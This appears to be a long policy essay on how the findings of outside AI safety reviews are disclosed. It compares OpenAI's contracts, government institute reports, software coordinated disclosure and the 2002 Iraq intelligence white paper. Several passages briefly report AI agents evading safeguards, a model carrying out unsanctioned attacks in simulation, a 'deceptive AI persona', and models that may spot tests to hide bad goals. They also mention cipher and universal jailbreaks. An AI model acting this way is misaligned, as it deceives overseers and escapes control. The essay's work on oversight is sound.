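In one excerpt, the duty of confidence ended two years after a disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stayed protected for as long as they remained trade secrets. This clause refers to a "Researcher", whereas the others refer to a "Supplier", so it may come from a different agreement and may not have covered every tester. A developer may have replaced the model several times within those two years, and even after that the trade-secret exception could still cover the training details that readers would need to interpret the findings.

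OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results. It listed several reports published after such a review, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on the model o1. The list shows that the company did not use its veto to suppress everything, but it does not show what the company refused or what testers decided not to submit.

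### Compliance reviews

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, consider a more limited kind of review, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety rules but not whether the rules are good enough. They worry that reviewers could leak secrets, and cite a count of 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also expect some employees to withhold information, since staff may fear retaliation or losing well-paid jobs. A record that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could also help prove negligence in court.

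These concerns lead them to keep the details private, but not the whole review. They list complete non-disclosure as an option, yet each of their three suggested approaches tells the public something:

- **Minimalist:** the developer publicly acknowledges the review.
- **More ambitious:** the developer publishes the overall result and gives key stakeholders a summary in private.
- **Comprehensive:** the developer publishes the summary and gives key stakeholders the detailed results in private.

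Employees could read a lightly redacted report under a nondisclosure agreement, while the board and senior managers would normally receive a detailed one.

The evidence about employees supports confidentiality less well than it first appears to. Workers who fear retaliation fear it from managers and colleagues, who are likely to read even a confidential report, so keeping the report from the public does not protect those workers. Anonymous interviews and strong whistleblower protection, which Homewood and colleagues also recommend, would help whether or not the findings were published. The risk of a lawsuit, however, does grow with the number of people who can read the report.

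### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI published new principles for outside assessments on 22 September 2026. They would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them ask for redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI also justified outside assessment partly as a way to keep the world informed and hold developers accountable (quoted in Pires, 2026, *OpenAI defende avaliações independentes da segurança da IA*). In the 2025 contract excerpts, by contrast, the starting assumption was that nothing would be published without the company's approval.

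Agreements under the new approach followed in November. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, described the terms of a six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Contract excerpts, 2025 | Transluce pilot, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the text | OpenAI must approve it in writing | Transluce has editorial control |
| Removing material | OpenAI can refuse approval | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
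| Unreleased models | Findings are confidential | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| The contract itself | Confidential | Transluce has described its main terms |
| Readers of the full findings | OpenAI | OpenAI, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

OpenAI gave up much of its control over the text, but the rule about unreleased models barely changed. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, so it may learn things about the company's newest systems that it cannot tell the public. Those systems matter most to METR's proposal for assessing loss of control.

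Apollo Research accepted a different restriction. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, it can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Engineers can therefore talk without expecting to see their offhand remarks in print. The restriction also gives OpenAI some control over testimony, although Apollo can say when the company has declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, just as American officials may not classify a document merely to avoid embarrassment.

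Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has the arrangement closest to a confidential review. The main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. It may still be useful, but a contractor who helps a company improve its models gives outsiders little independent assurance about those models.

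### Who can act on a secret finding

Hill made a similar criticism of Amodei's proposal. She said that if an AI company chooses its reviewers, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department, which a company can already set up without calling it outside oversight.

Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed that testers have no veto. He thought they could still record a risk the developer missed and force the company to make an informed decision before release. This helps when managers did not know about the problem, but does little when they know and prefer to accept the risk.

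Some officials receive private information about AI risks. Under California's SB 53, developers must submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on internal deployments. But the developer writes these summaries, so an official may never see a reviewer's objection to the underlying assessment. The law provides for fines but does not let officials halt an activity, as a bank regulator can.

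Secrecy can also make legislators suspicious. In September 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about AI agents that had evaded the company's safeguards. He said he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures. A developer may have good reasons to restrict a review, but people who cannot read the findings have little way to tell whether it does.

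OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the best answer so far to the objection, because it can require safety measures and halt a model's release. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, which will receive the complete findings even if OpenAI's managers dislike them. But the committee belongs to the board of a foundation with a large stake in the company's success, and Transluce doesn't mention any duty for the committee to respond publicly. If Transluce found that an internal-only model was deceiving its operators and the committee decided to do nothing, Transluce could not publish the finding.

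## The case for releasing findings in stages

Under OpenAI's pilot, the Safety and Security Committee can read a finding about an internal-only model, but Transluce is never allowed to publish it. People who favour release in stages would still let some readers see the finding in confidence, give wider groups a less detailed version, and set a date or event after which confidentiality ends.

Releasing findings in stages is appealing because the reasons for secrecy usually weaken with time, for example once a developer has repaired a faulty monitor. But somebody has to choose the first readers and the date when secrecy ends, and a developer may prefer friendly readers and a distant date.

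### Versions for different readers

METR set out an early form of this position in June 2025, in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* If a company cannot safely publish something, it could share it with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Officials may have legal powers or be able to warn other agencies. Researchers can test whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. Intermediaries can read the confidential material and tell the public how far they agree with the company, as METR did for Anthropic a few months later.

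METR also noted that pressure to disclose may discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, because it would then have to report what it found. Charnock and colleagues repeat this concern in their paper on internal deployments. Sharing findings with a smaller audience reduces public embarrassment, but they concede that a regulator may still find the practices worrying. A company that fears regulators more than bad publicity therefore gains little from a confidential first stage.

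Under one proposal, a developer would tell auditors and regulators which model family an internal model belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay. It would also report on internal use every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The public version of these reports could take little extra work, since California and New York already require confidential quarterly summaries that a developer could redact and publish.

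Brundage and colleagues would also let a middle group of other employees and relevant government bodies read a lightly redacted report. The auditor would attest that the public summary is fair. This attestation guards against a developer that summarises selectively, though it will not satisfy a reader who shares Gyges's doubts about the reviewer.

California's SB 53 already sets strict deadlines for the first stage. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The last stage gives much less detail, in a yearly report from 2027 in which the state's emergency services office combines the incidents and removes the names before sending it to the legislature and governor.

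### Government institutes as confidential readers

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests AI models with the developers' cooperation. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave both bodies non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways around them, including disguising requests in cipher and using "universal jailbreaks", which are general methods of defeating a model's safeguards. The companies strengthened the filters and later published accounts of the work. The companies therefore learned of the flaws first, and the public later learned what kinds of flaws they were.

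The UK's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, began cautiously. It said it would publish a "select portion" of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests. Its first results, released in May 2024, identified the five models only by colours such as red and purple, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), so readers could learn what leading models could do but could not hold any company to account.

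The institute, usually called AISI, has since become much more open. It has published evaluations of named models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It has also published early lessons from attacking AI companies' internal monitors, and a report on an incident in its own testing in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations.

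The UK's AI Security Institute shares more with some readers than with the public. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts among those who receive the institute's findings. For the public, the institute pooled two years of testing into a single report in December 2025. It had found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection varied between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Pooling protects the details of each company's safeguards, but customers cannot tell from those two findings alone which company has the weakest.

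The American body has moved in the opposite direction. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the government refocused it on national security. Hsiao reported in June 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government had renamed it by then, and officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

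One exception is the joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that the British institute published with the American center in July 2026. It concluded that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyberattack skills, a result the US government has an obvious interest in publishing.

The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

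Politics probably explains much of the difference in what the two institutes publish, since they had similar access to models and for a time worked on the same ones. This is a serious weakness in any plan that relies on a government to release findings later, because whoever controls the institute can cancel the later stage, and a developer's customers may not notice that anything is missing.

### How software researchers use deadlines

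Security researchers use a practice called coordinated disclosure to keep the second stage from being skipped. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and sets a date for publishing the details, which gives the maker time to write a fix. The researcher publishes soon after the fix comes out, or on the set date even if the maker isn't ready.

The CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University since 1988, normally gives the software's maker 45 days before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

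Project Zero enforces its deadline even when the result is awkward. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, and Microsoft complained that customers would suffer. Google later added some flexibility for software makers who are nearly ready. But a maker who knows the deadline will be enforced has a strong reason to hurry, which a private letter does not provide.

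In July 2025 Google's Project Zero team added an earlier stage to its disclosure process. About a week after reporting a flaw, it now announces the product, its maker, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline, without technical details. A reviewer of an AI safety plan could likewise announce that it had reported a serious weakness in a developer's monitoring and when it would publish the details. Neither the reviewer nor the developer could then quietly drop the matter, and an attacker would learn little.

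Secrets that many parties keep for a long time tend to leak. In June 2017 Google researchers told chip makers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let one program read another's data. The companies planned to announce the flaws together on 9 January 2018, but journalists and outside programmers worked out enough from the early fixes to force the announcement six days early. Even so, the companies had seven months to prepare.

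Several groups want to bring this practice to AI. The British institute and the country's National Cyber Security Centre explored how to adapt it for AI safeguards in September 2025. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends formal disclosure protocols under which an evaluator who finds a dangerous capability in a model would have to tell the developer within a set number of hours. The paper, from a project Google supported, also ranks the security risks of different kinds of access. It places evaluation data and results among the least risky overall, but warns that red-team findings and threat models could help someone plan an attack.

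Project Zero's practice of publishing on a deadline applies only partly to reviews of AI safety plans. Anyone can buy a copy of Windows and study it, so Project Zero needs no permission from Microsoft and can publish over its objections. An embedded reviewer can enforce a deadline only if the contract with the developer contains one.

Some findings also don't describe a flaw that can be patched like a software bug. For example, nobody had a reason to wait 90 days before publishing METR's 2025 doubts about the chain of thought. Coordinated disclosure makes most sense for the smaller set of findings that describe how to defeat a safeguard.

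METR used some features of staged release for its 2026 industry-wide report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could ask for redactions of non-public information. METR then showed them the public draft a week before publication, only to give them notice. The assessment ended on 16 March and the report came out on 19 May, about nine weeks later. METR stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

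### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic published a joint statement with OpenAI about a discovery far more dangerous than most review findings (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so organisations will have to replace the affected algorithms.

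The companies released the information in steps:

1. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.
2. On 2 December the National Security Agency advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to resist quantum computers. These use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.
3. Three days later the companies confirmed publicly that the weaknesses existed.
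4. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings.

The public could act on this limited information. A bank can start replacing its old algorithms without knowing how the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own replacement from several years away to the first half of 2027. According to the statement, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

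Partial disclosure had a drawback, though. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the companies spoke. People who know that a danger exists but not how large it is may guess badly, and some of them trade on their guesses.

Outsiders also cannot check the claim in the usual way. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of another attack, which weakened HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages, and affected no system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that an attack of this kind runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so its discoverers can share the code for anyone to confirm that it works. In December, only people whom the companies or the government had let in could test the claim.

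The largest gap is that neither company said when it would publish its methods, or what would have to happen first. One obvious condition would be to wait until the internet has replaced the weak algorithms, but the slowest organisations may take many years, and the methods could stay secret until they finish. The secret might not last that long. The companies themselves point out that American labs are not the only ones doing this research, and two of them had already found weaknesses separately.

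The statement is also an easier case than an adversarial review. Anthropic and OpenAI found flaws in mathematics that other people had designed, so publishing the details would not have embarrassed them. When a reviewer finds a flaw in a developer's own safeguards, publishing the details can be dangerous and can also embarrass the developer. The developer can then cite the danger when it is really worried about embarrassment, and outsiders will struggle to tell which reason is real. A fixed release date limits this problem because the details come out either way.

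### Secrecy that ends by rule

The US government has tried to set time limits on its own secrets. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, an official who classifies information should choose a date or event for its declassification. If the official cannot choose one, the limit is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified on 31 December of the twenty-fifth year after their creation, even if nobody has reviewed them.

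Agencies can obtain exemptions in nine categories, including information that would expose a human source, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or damage American code-making and code-breaking. Most exempted records lose protection after 50 years. Anyone may ask an agency to review a particular record sooner.

The main strength of automatic declassification is that a document becomes public even if everyone forgets about it. Under the terms in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, a forgotten finding about an unreleased model would have stayed secret. But those who hold the secrets can change the release date. President Clinton introduced automatic declassification in 1995 and gave agencies until 2000 to prepare. He and his successor extended the deadline, and the rule did not take effect until the end of 2006.

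Twenty-five years is too long a wait for most of the people a document concerns. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, called Team B, challenge the intelligence agencies' estimate of Soviet aims. Team B finished its report that December, and *The New York Times* carried a leaked account the same month. The government released the text in 1992, the year after the Soviet Union dissolved.

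The 1992 release came nine years earlier than the 25-year rule would have required, yet it was still too late for any decision the report was about. It could help historians and officials who wanted to run a similar exercise, but not the members of Congress who had voted on defence budgets in the late 1970s or the voters who had judged them. The public read the dissents in the 2002 Iraq estimate much sooner, though only after the invasion.

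The second stage can come sooner. In November 2007, US intelligence agencies finished an estimate concluding that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. On 3 December they published its key judgments and kept the rest classified. The public text included a disagreement about confidence. The agencies were highly confident that the halt had happened, but the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that it covered the entire programme.

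The short version still misled some readers. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" meant designing weapons and enriching uranium in secret, but not Iran's declared enrichment, which continued. Many people took the headline to mean that the danger had passed. A public summary should define its terms in the main text, since most of its readers will never see the full report.

### How long a delay suits AI

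The release dates of Anthropic's Opus models give a rough measure of how quickly a finding goes out of date. Opus 4 came out on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Three new versions came out in 259 days, or one every 86 days on average.

Some of those releases were modest updates, so a stricter count would include only whole-number generations. Anthropic released the first Claude 3 models on 4 March 2024 and Claude 4 on 22 May 2025, a gap of 444 days. The table covers a hypothetical report on Opus 4, finished the day the model was released. Its figures for one year and 25 years are extrapolated from the pace of each count.

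| Delay | Date of publication | Newer versions of Opus by then | Newer whole-number generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | August 2025 | 1 | 0 |
| One year | May 2026 | about 4 | at most 1 |
| 25 years | May 2050 | about 106 | about 20 |

Neither pace is likely to hold until 2050, but the 25-year figure is so large that the error hardly matters. A one-year delay is more debatable. On the stricter count, the findings might still describe the current generation, while on the other they would describe a model that the company had replaced several times. Even the two-year limit in one of OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts would have covered about eight Opus releases.

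Reviews take time as well. METR published its review of the risk from Opus 4 in October 2025, after Opus 4.1 had come out in August. A further 90-day delay would have pushed the findings into January 2026, after the release of Opus 4.5. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

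However, not all findings become outdated this quickly. A measurement of what Opus 4 could do is of little use for judging a model two versions later. An objection to Anthropic's reasoning about hidden motives may apply to every model for which the company uses that reasoning. A flaw in the monitoring system lasts until somebody repairs it, whichever model is running. Old findings of the last two kinds therefore remain useful, but an unrepaired flaw also remains dangerous after a newer model arrives.

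Different parts of the report therefore need different delays. Criticism of the reasoning can come out once the developer has had a week or two to correct factual errors. A description of how to defeat a safeguard can wait until the safeguard is repaired, normally for no more than 90 days, with a public notice in the meantime that the flaw exists. If the repair takes longer, a short extension with a published reason is better than an open-ended one. The Spectre embargo lasted seven months, but chip makers had to change products already built into millions of other companies' machines, whereas an AI developer controls its own monitors.

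The start date of the publication delay matters as much as its length. If the delay starts when a model goes on sale, it never starts for a model the company only uses internally. Starting it on the day the reviewer delivers the finding would avoid this, and the developer would have no reason to postpone a release to hold back the report.

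## The 2002 Iraq estimate, published without its dissents

A staged release works only if the early public version is faithful to the text that stays secret. On 1 October 2002, US intelligence agencies approved a secret National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons for Congress, which was about to vote on going to war. On 4 October, the CIA issued a short public white paper on the same subject. According to *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004), it was the only comprehensive assessment of those weapons that the public saw before the war.

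The government later released enough of the estimate for outsiders to compare it with the public version. The fullest comparison is in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

### What the agencies told Congress

Several senators asked for the estimate in September 2002. The agencies finished it in about three weeks, though such a document normally takes them months. They judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. The main physical evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought these were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb.

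The agencies also judged that Iraq had chemical weapons, with a stockpile of perhaps 100 to 500 metric tons, and had begun making more. They thought most of its biological programme was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War, and that Iraq was developing a drone to spread biological agents. After the invasion, investigators found no such stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

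Three parts of the government recorded dissents in the estimate, as is normal in classified work. The text appears in the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*.

- The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research thought the evidence too weak to show that Iraq had a coherent nuclear weapons programme. It considered the tubes far more likely to be for artillery rockets, and it called claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".
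- The Energy Department, home to the government's nuclear experts, agreed that the programme had restarted but thought the tubes were probably not part of it.
- The Air Force's intelligence director thought the drone was mainly for reconnaissance because it was so small.

Nobody dissented from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

The phrase "most agencies" made the nuclear case look stronger than it was. Only four of the agencies involved analysed intelligence from every kind of source, and they split evenly on the tubes, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency on one side and State and Energy on the other. The majority came from counting two agencies whose main job was to collect intelligence.

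A dissent could also be hard to find. The main text stated on page 24 that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure" uranium ore, but the State Department's dissent about African uranium was in an annex on page 84.

### What the public read

The committee set passages from the two documents side by side. These five show the main kinds of change:

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
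|---|---|---|
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | The same without "We judge that", and with "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" added to the ways Iraq might deliver them |
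| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
| Drone | "Probably intended" to deliver biological agents, with the Air Force's objection | "Most analysts" believe this, with no objection |

The committee concluded that the agencies had "misrepresented their judgments to the public" by removing the caveats. It also criticised the omission of the dissenting agencies' names. The Energy Department and the Air Force were the government's leading experts on the questions where they dissented, but readers were told only that "some" specialists disagreed.

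The words about the US homeland made the threat sound greater than the estimate did. The agencies had told Congress that Iraq would probably attempt attacks inside the United States only if it feared for the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge. Neither the CIA's director, George Tenet, nor the official who had overseen the estimate knew who had added the words when the committee asked them, according to an aide quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

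The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) lists several omissions from the white paper that made Iraq look less dangerous, such as the judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. The committee's vice chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, was therefore not quite right when he told reporters that the changes all made Iraq look more dangerous. But the white paper also left out a box showing Congress how confident the agencies were in each main judgment. They had only low confidence in their judgments about when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda.

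### How the drafters explained the changes

The white paper began separately from the estimate. A committee of officials at the White House asked for a public paper in May 2002, and a CIA analyst finished an early draft that month. In September the drafters decided the paper needed a stronger summary, so they adapted the estimate's key judgments and put them at the front. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, told Frontline, in *The October '02 National Intelligence Estimate*, that the result was "kind of stitched together in the last minute".

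The official in charge, Paul Pillar, had told his staff to avoid the word "we" because the paper might be published in the name of the whole government, and readers would not know who "we" meant. He told the committee that this was a matter of style. Yet the agencies' 1998 white paper on Iraq used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

Other drafters gave a security reason for leaving out the agencies' names. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use this as a cover story. This concern was serious, but the white paper already included the rocket explanation in general form, so naming the Energy Department would have given Iraq only an authority to quote.

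The drafters had a better case for omitting the section on when Saddam Hussein might use his weapons, since one of them feared it would show him how the Americans read his intentions. Even so, only a few days later, on 7 October, the CIA declassified part of that section in a letter to Senator Bob Graham, then the committee's chairman. The declassified part included the judgment that Iraq seemed, for the moment, to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States.

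### How the rest came out

The war began in March 2003, and the government released the estimate in pieces afterwards.

- On 18 July 2003 the White House published the key judgments and parts of the dissents. Ten days earlier the vice president's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, had shared similar material with a reporter. He later testified that President Bush had authorised this, according to the National Security Archive's *What the President Leaked* (2006).
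- On 1 June 2004 the CIA answered a Freedom of Information Act request from the same archive, a research group at George Washington University. It sent 93 pages, of which 79 were blank. Apart from title pages and lists of names, the remaining text had all come out the year before.
- On 9 July 2004 the Senate committee published its report, with many quotations from the estimate. The CIA had first wanted to black out about half of the report, by Senate sources' estimate, and settled for 16 per cent after a month of argument, as the National Security Archive (2004) recounts.
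- By April 2006 the government had still officially declassified only those 14 pages of the estimate.
- In January 2015 a website that collects government records obtained a much fuller copy by asking for a declassification review. A second review added more text in December 2018. Both versions are on The Black Vault's page *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction, October 2002*.

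The public therefore waited nine months for the main dissents and more than twelve years for most of the evidence. By July 2003 there was no Iraqi regime left to exploit the information, so that month's release does not prove that the government could have published everything in 2002. But the released text of the dissents revealed little about how the intelligence was collected. The State Department's argument about the tubes, for example, rested on how many Iraq wanted, how it had tested them and how little it had done to hide the purchases. Only the information about testing seems likely to have come from a sensitive source.

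### How many members of Congress read the estimate

Any member of Congress could read the full text before the vote. In 2004 Priest reported in *The Washington Post* that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary. Her sources were congressional aides responsible for guarding the document.

Three years later, 22 senators said they had read all of it, according to The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*. Another 38 offices said their senator had not read it all or could not remember. The committee's spokeswoman said no record existed, while a former senior aide put the number below ten. Jackson, in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, suspected that the 22 was inflated, since by 2007 it was embarrassing to admit having voted on a war without reading the evidence. The true number is probably closer to the aide's figure, but the aide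 was also relying on memory or on logs that nobody has produced.

Most members therefore relied on the key judgments, briefings and staff memos. The key judgments included all three dissenters' main objections, so someone who read only those pages had a better account than the public did. But a State Department analyst told the committee that the key judgments did not properly reflect the longer text, and that the drafters had lacked the time to fix this.

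### Secrecy, drafting and the power of a dissent

Graham read the estimate and voted against the war partly because of its dissents, which he thought the public version had left out. In *Rushing Past Warning Signs* (2007), he recalled the debate over the tubes as missing entirely from that version, which overstates the change. His broader complaint about secrecy, made to Frontline, is harder to answer. He said that members who knew the public version was misleading could not explain why without revealing classified information.

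Secrecy explains why nobody could correct the white paper, but most of the damage came from the drafting, and the drafters could have avoided it while keeping every real secret. Deleting "we judge" and changing a named department to "some" protected no sources. The only deletion with a plausible security purpose was that of the phrase about having little specific information on the chemical stockpile, since Iraq might have learned from it how well it had hidden things. Even there, a drafter could have written that confidence was limited.

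People still disagree about how far the drafters meant to persuade. *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (Prados, 2008) compared a July 2002 draft with the final paper and found that the changes consistently strengthened the charges against Iraq. McLaughlin denied any intention to present something different from the estimate. Pillar came to regret his part because he thought officials had requested the paper to win public support for a war. That purpose would explain the changes better than haste does, although haste could account for some of them.

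An honest summary might still have changed very little. David Kay, who led the search for Iraq's weapons after the invasion, called the difference between the classified and public versions "practically trivial" because both rested on very little new information. The Senate committee found that most of the estimate's major judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. One of the worst sentences, that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", is the same in both versions. A CIA analyst told the committee that it should have carried a caveat in the classified version too.

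The full text did not persuade all its readers to oppose the war. Senator Patrick Leahy said it was enough to make him vote no, but Senator Pat Roberts also read it and concluded that Iraq had the weapons. Senator Joseph Biden, who said he had read it, voted for the war. Senator Russ Feingold voted no after seeing only a draft and attending briefings. Jackson doubts that a wider readership would have produced more sceptics, since even the State Department saw signs of a limited nuclear effort. Pillar thought the estimate could not have caused the war because the administration had never asked for an estimate.

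Jackson and Pillar are probably right about the vote, but a dissent can also limit what officials claim in public. One example is the speech Secretary of State Colin Powell gave to the United Nations in February 2003, making the case against Iraq. His chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, told Frontline that Powell grew uneasy after hearing about the dispute over the tubes, so he told the Security Council that experts disagreed. Nobody told Powell that other officials doubted the defector code-named Curveball, the main source for Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories, and he presented the laboratories without any such warning.

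Wilkerson had an interest in defending his former boss, and he admitted that he did not know what Powell would have done with the other doubts. Powell also still endorsed the nuclear conclusion. But Powell did tell his listeners about the disagreement he knew of, and the doubts he left out were ones he did not know about.

### What a summary has to keep

A public summary of an AI safety plan review can leave out sources, methods and whole sections and still be fair, provided that it keeps the reviewers' degree of confidence and tells readers who disagreed, about what and how strongly. A developer that wrote "most reviewers found the risk acceptable" would repeat the white paper's mistake if the one reviewer who disagreed was the only one to have tested the safeguards. So would a developer that presented a tentative private estimate as a firm one in public.

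Rewriting is also harder to detect than redaction. Graham had expected the usual black lines, which show readers that something is missing, but he received a new document that looked complete. The June 2004 copy had blank pages, so it misled nobody, but readers could learn almost nothing from it.

METR's redaction statements would catch part of this problem. To catch the rest, a reviewer would need the right to read the developer's summary before publication and to state publicly whether it represents the reviewer's view fairly. The Energy Department could have made such a statement in one sentence in October 2002 without revealing sources or methods, but the process used to produce the white paper gave it no opportunity to do so.

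## What AI developers have removed from published reviews

The Senate committee could catch the changes in the Iraq white paper because it had both texts. METR has been in a similar position with Anthropic's risk reports. It reads the full version, usually with some unpublished evidence, and tells the public roughly what is missing. Until the autumn of 2026, METR described only small removals, which Anthropic had made in its own documents. In November, Anthropic removed much more, this time from METR's report.

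### October 2025: the first redactions

For the 2025 sabotage report, METR received both the complete text and the version Anthropic meant to publish. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the kind and amount of material removed, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any cut affected a point on which the two organisations disagreed. METR calls this last criterion materiality. It matters most to readers, because a single missing number can be more important to an argument than a long passage.

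Anthropic made small cuts, removing technical details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how one generation differs from the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. It said it wanted to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that one of these reasons applied to everything removed and that competitors would plausibly have gained from reading it. METR also confirmed that Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, so readers could assume that the rest of the text was complete.

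METR considered only one group of redactions material to its assessment, those concerning how Opus 4.1 compared with Opus 4. Anthropic applied its conclusion to both models, so it had to show that Opus 4.1 was not much more capable. Part of the evidence was "effective compute", an estimate of how much computing power a model would have needed if training methods had stayed the same. METR advised Anthropic to summarise what it had removed on this subject. The published report then stated that Anthropic had shared an estimate for Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the rest, but this means outside readers cannot see evidence that METR relied on in agreeing with the conclusion about Opus 4.1.

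METR also learned a good deal that was never in the report, so its absence left no visible gap in the text. At the start of the review, METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming the assumptions the review would most depend on. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. It later asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, and what the company had done about a "deceptive AI persona" that appeared in early versions of the model.

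### March 2026: five passages and two dozen answers

The reviewers disputed more of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* rates fifteen claims. METR agreed with ten and mostly agreed with four. The remaining claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR was uncertain about this, partly because a model may recognise an artificial test and behave well during it. METR still accepted that the overall risk was very low, though it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

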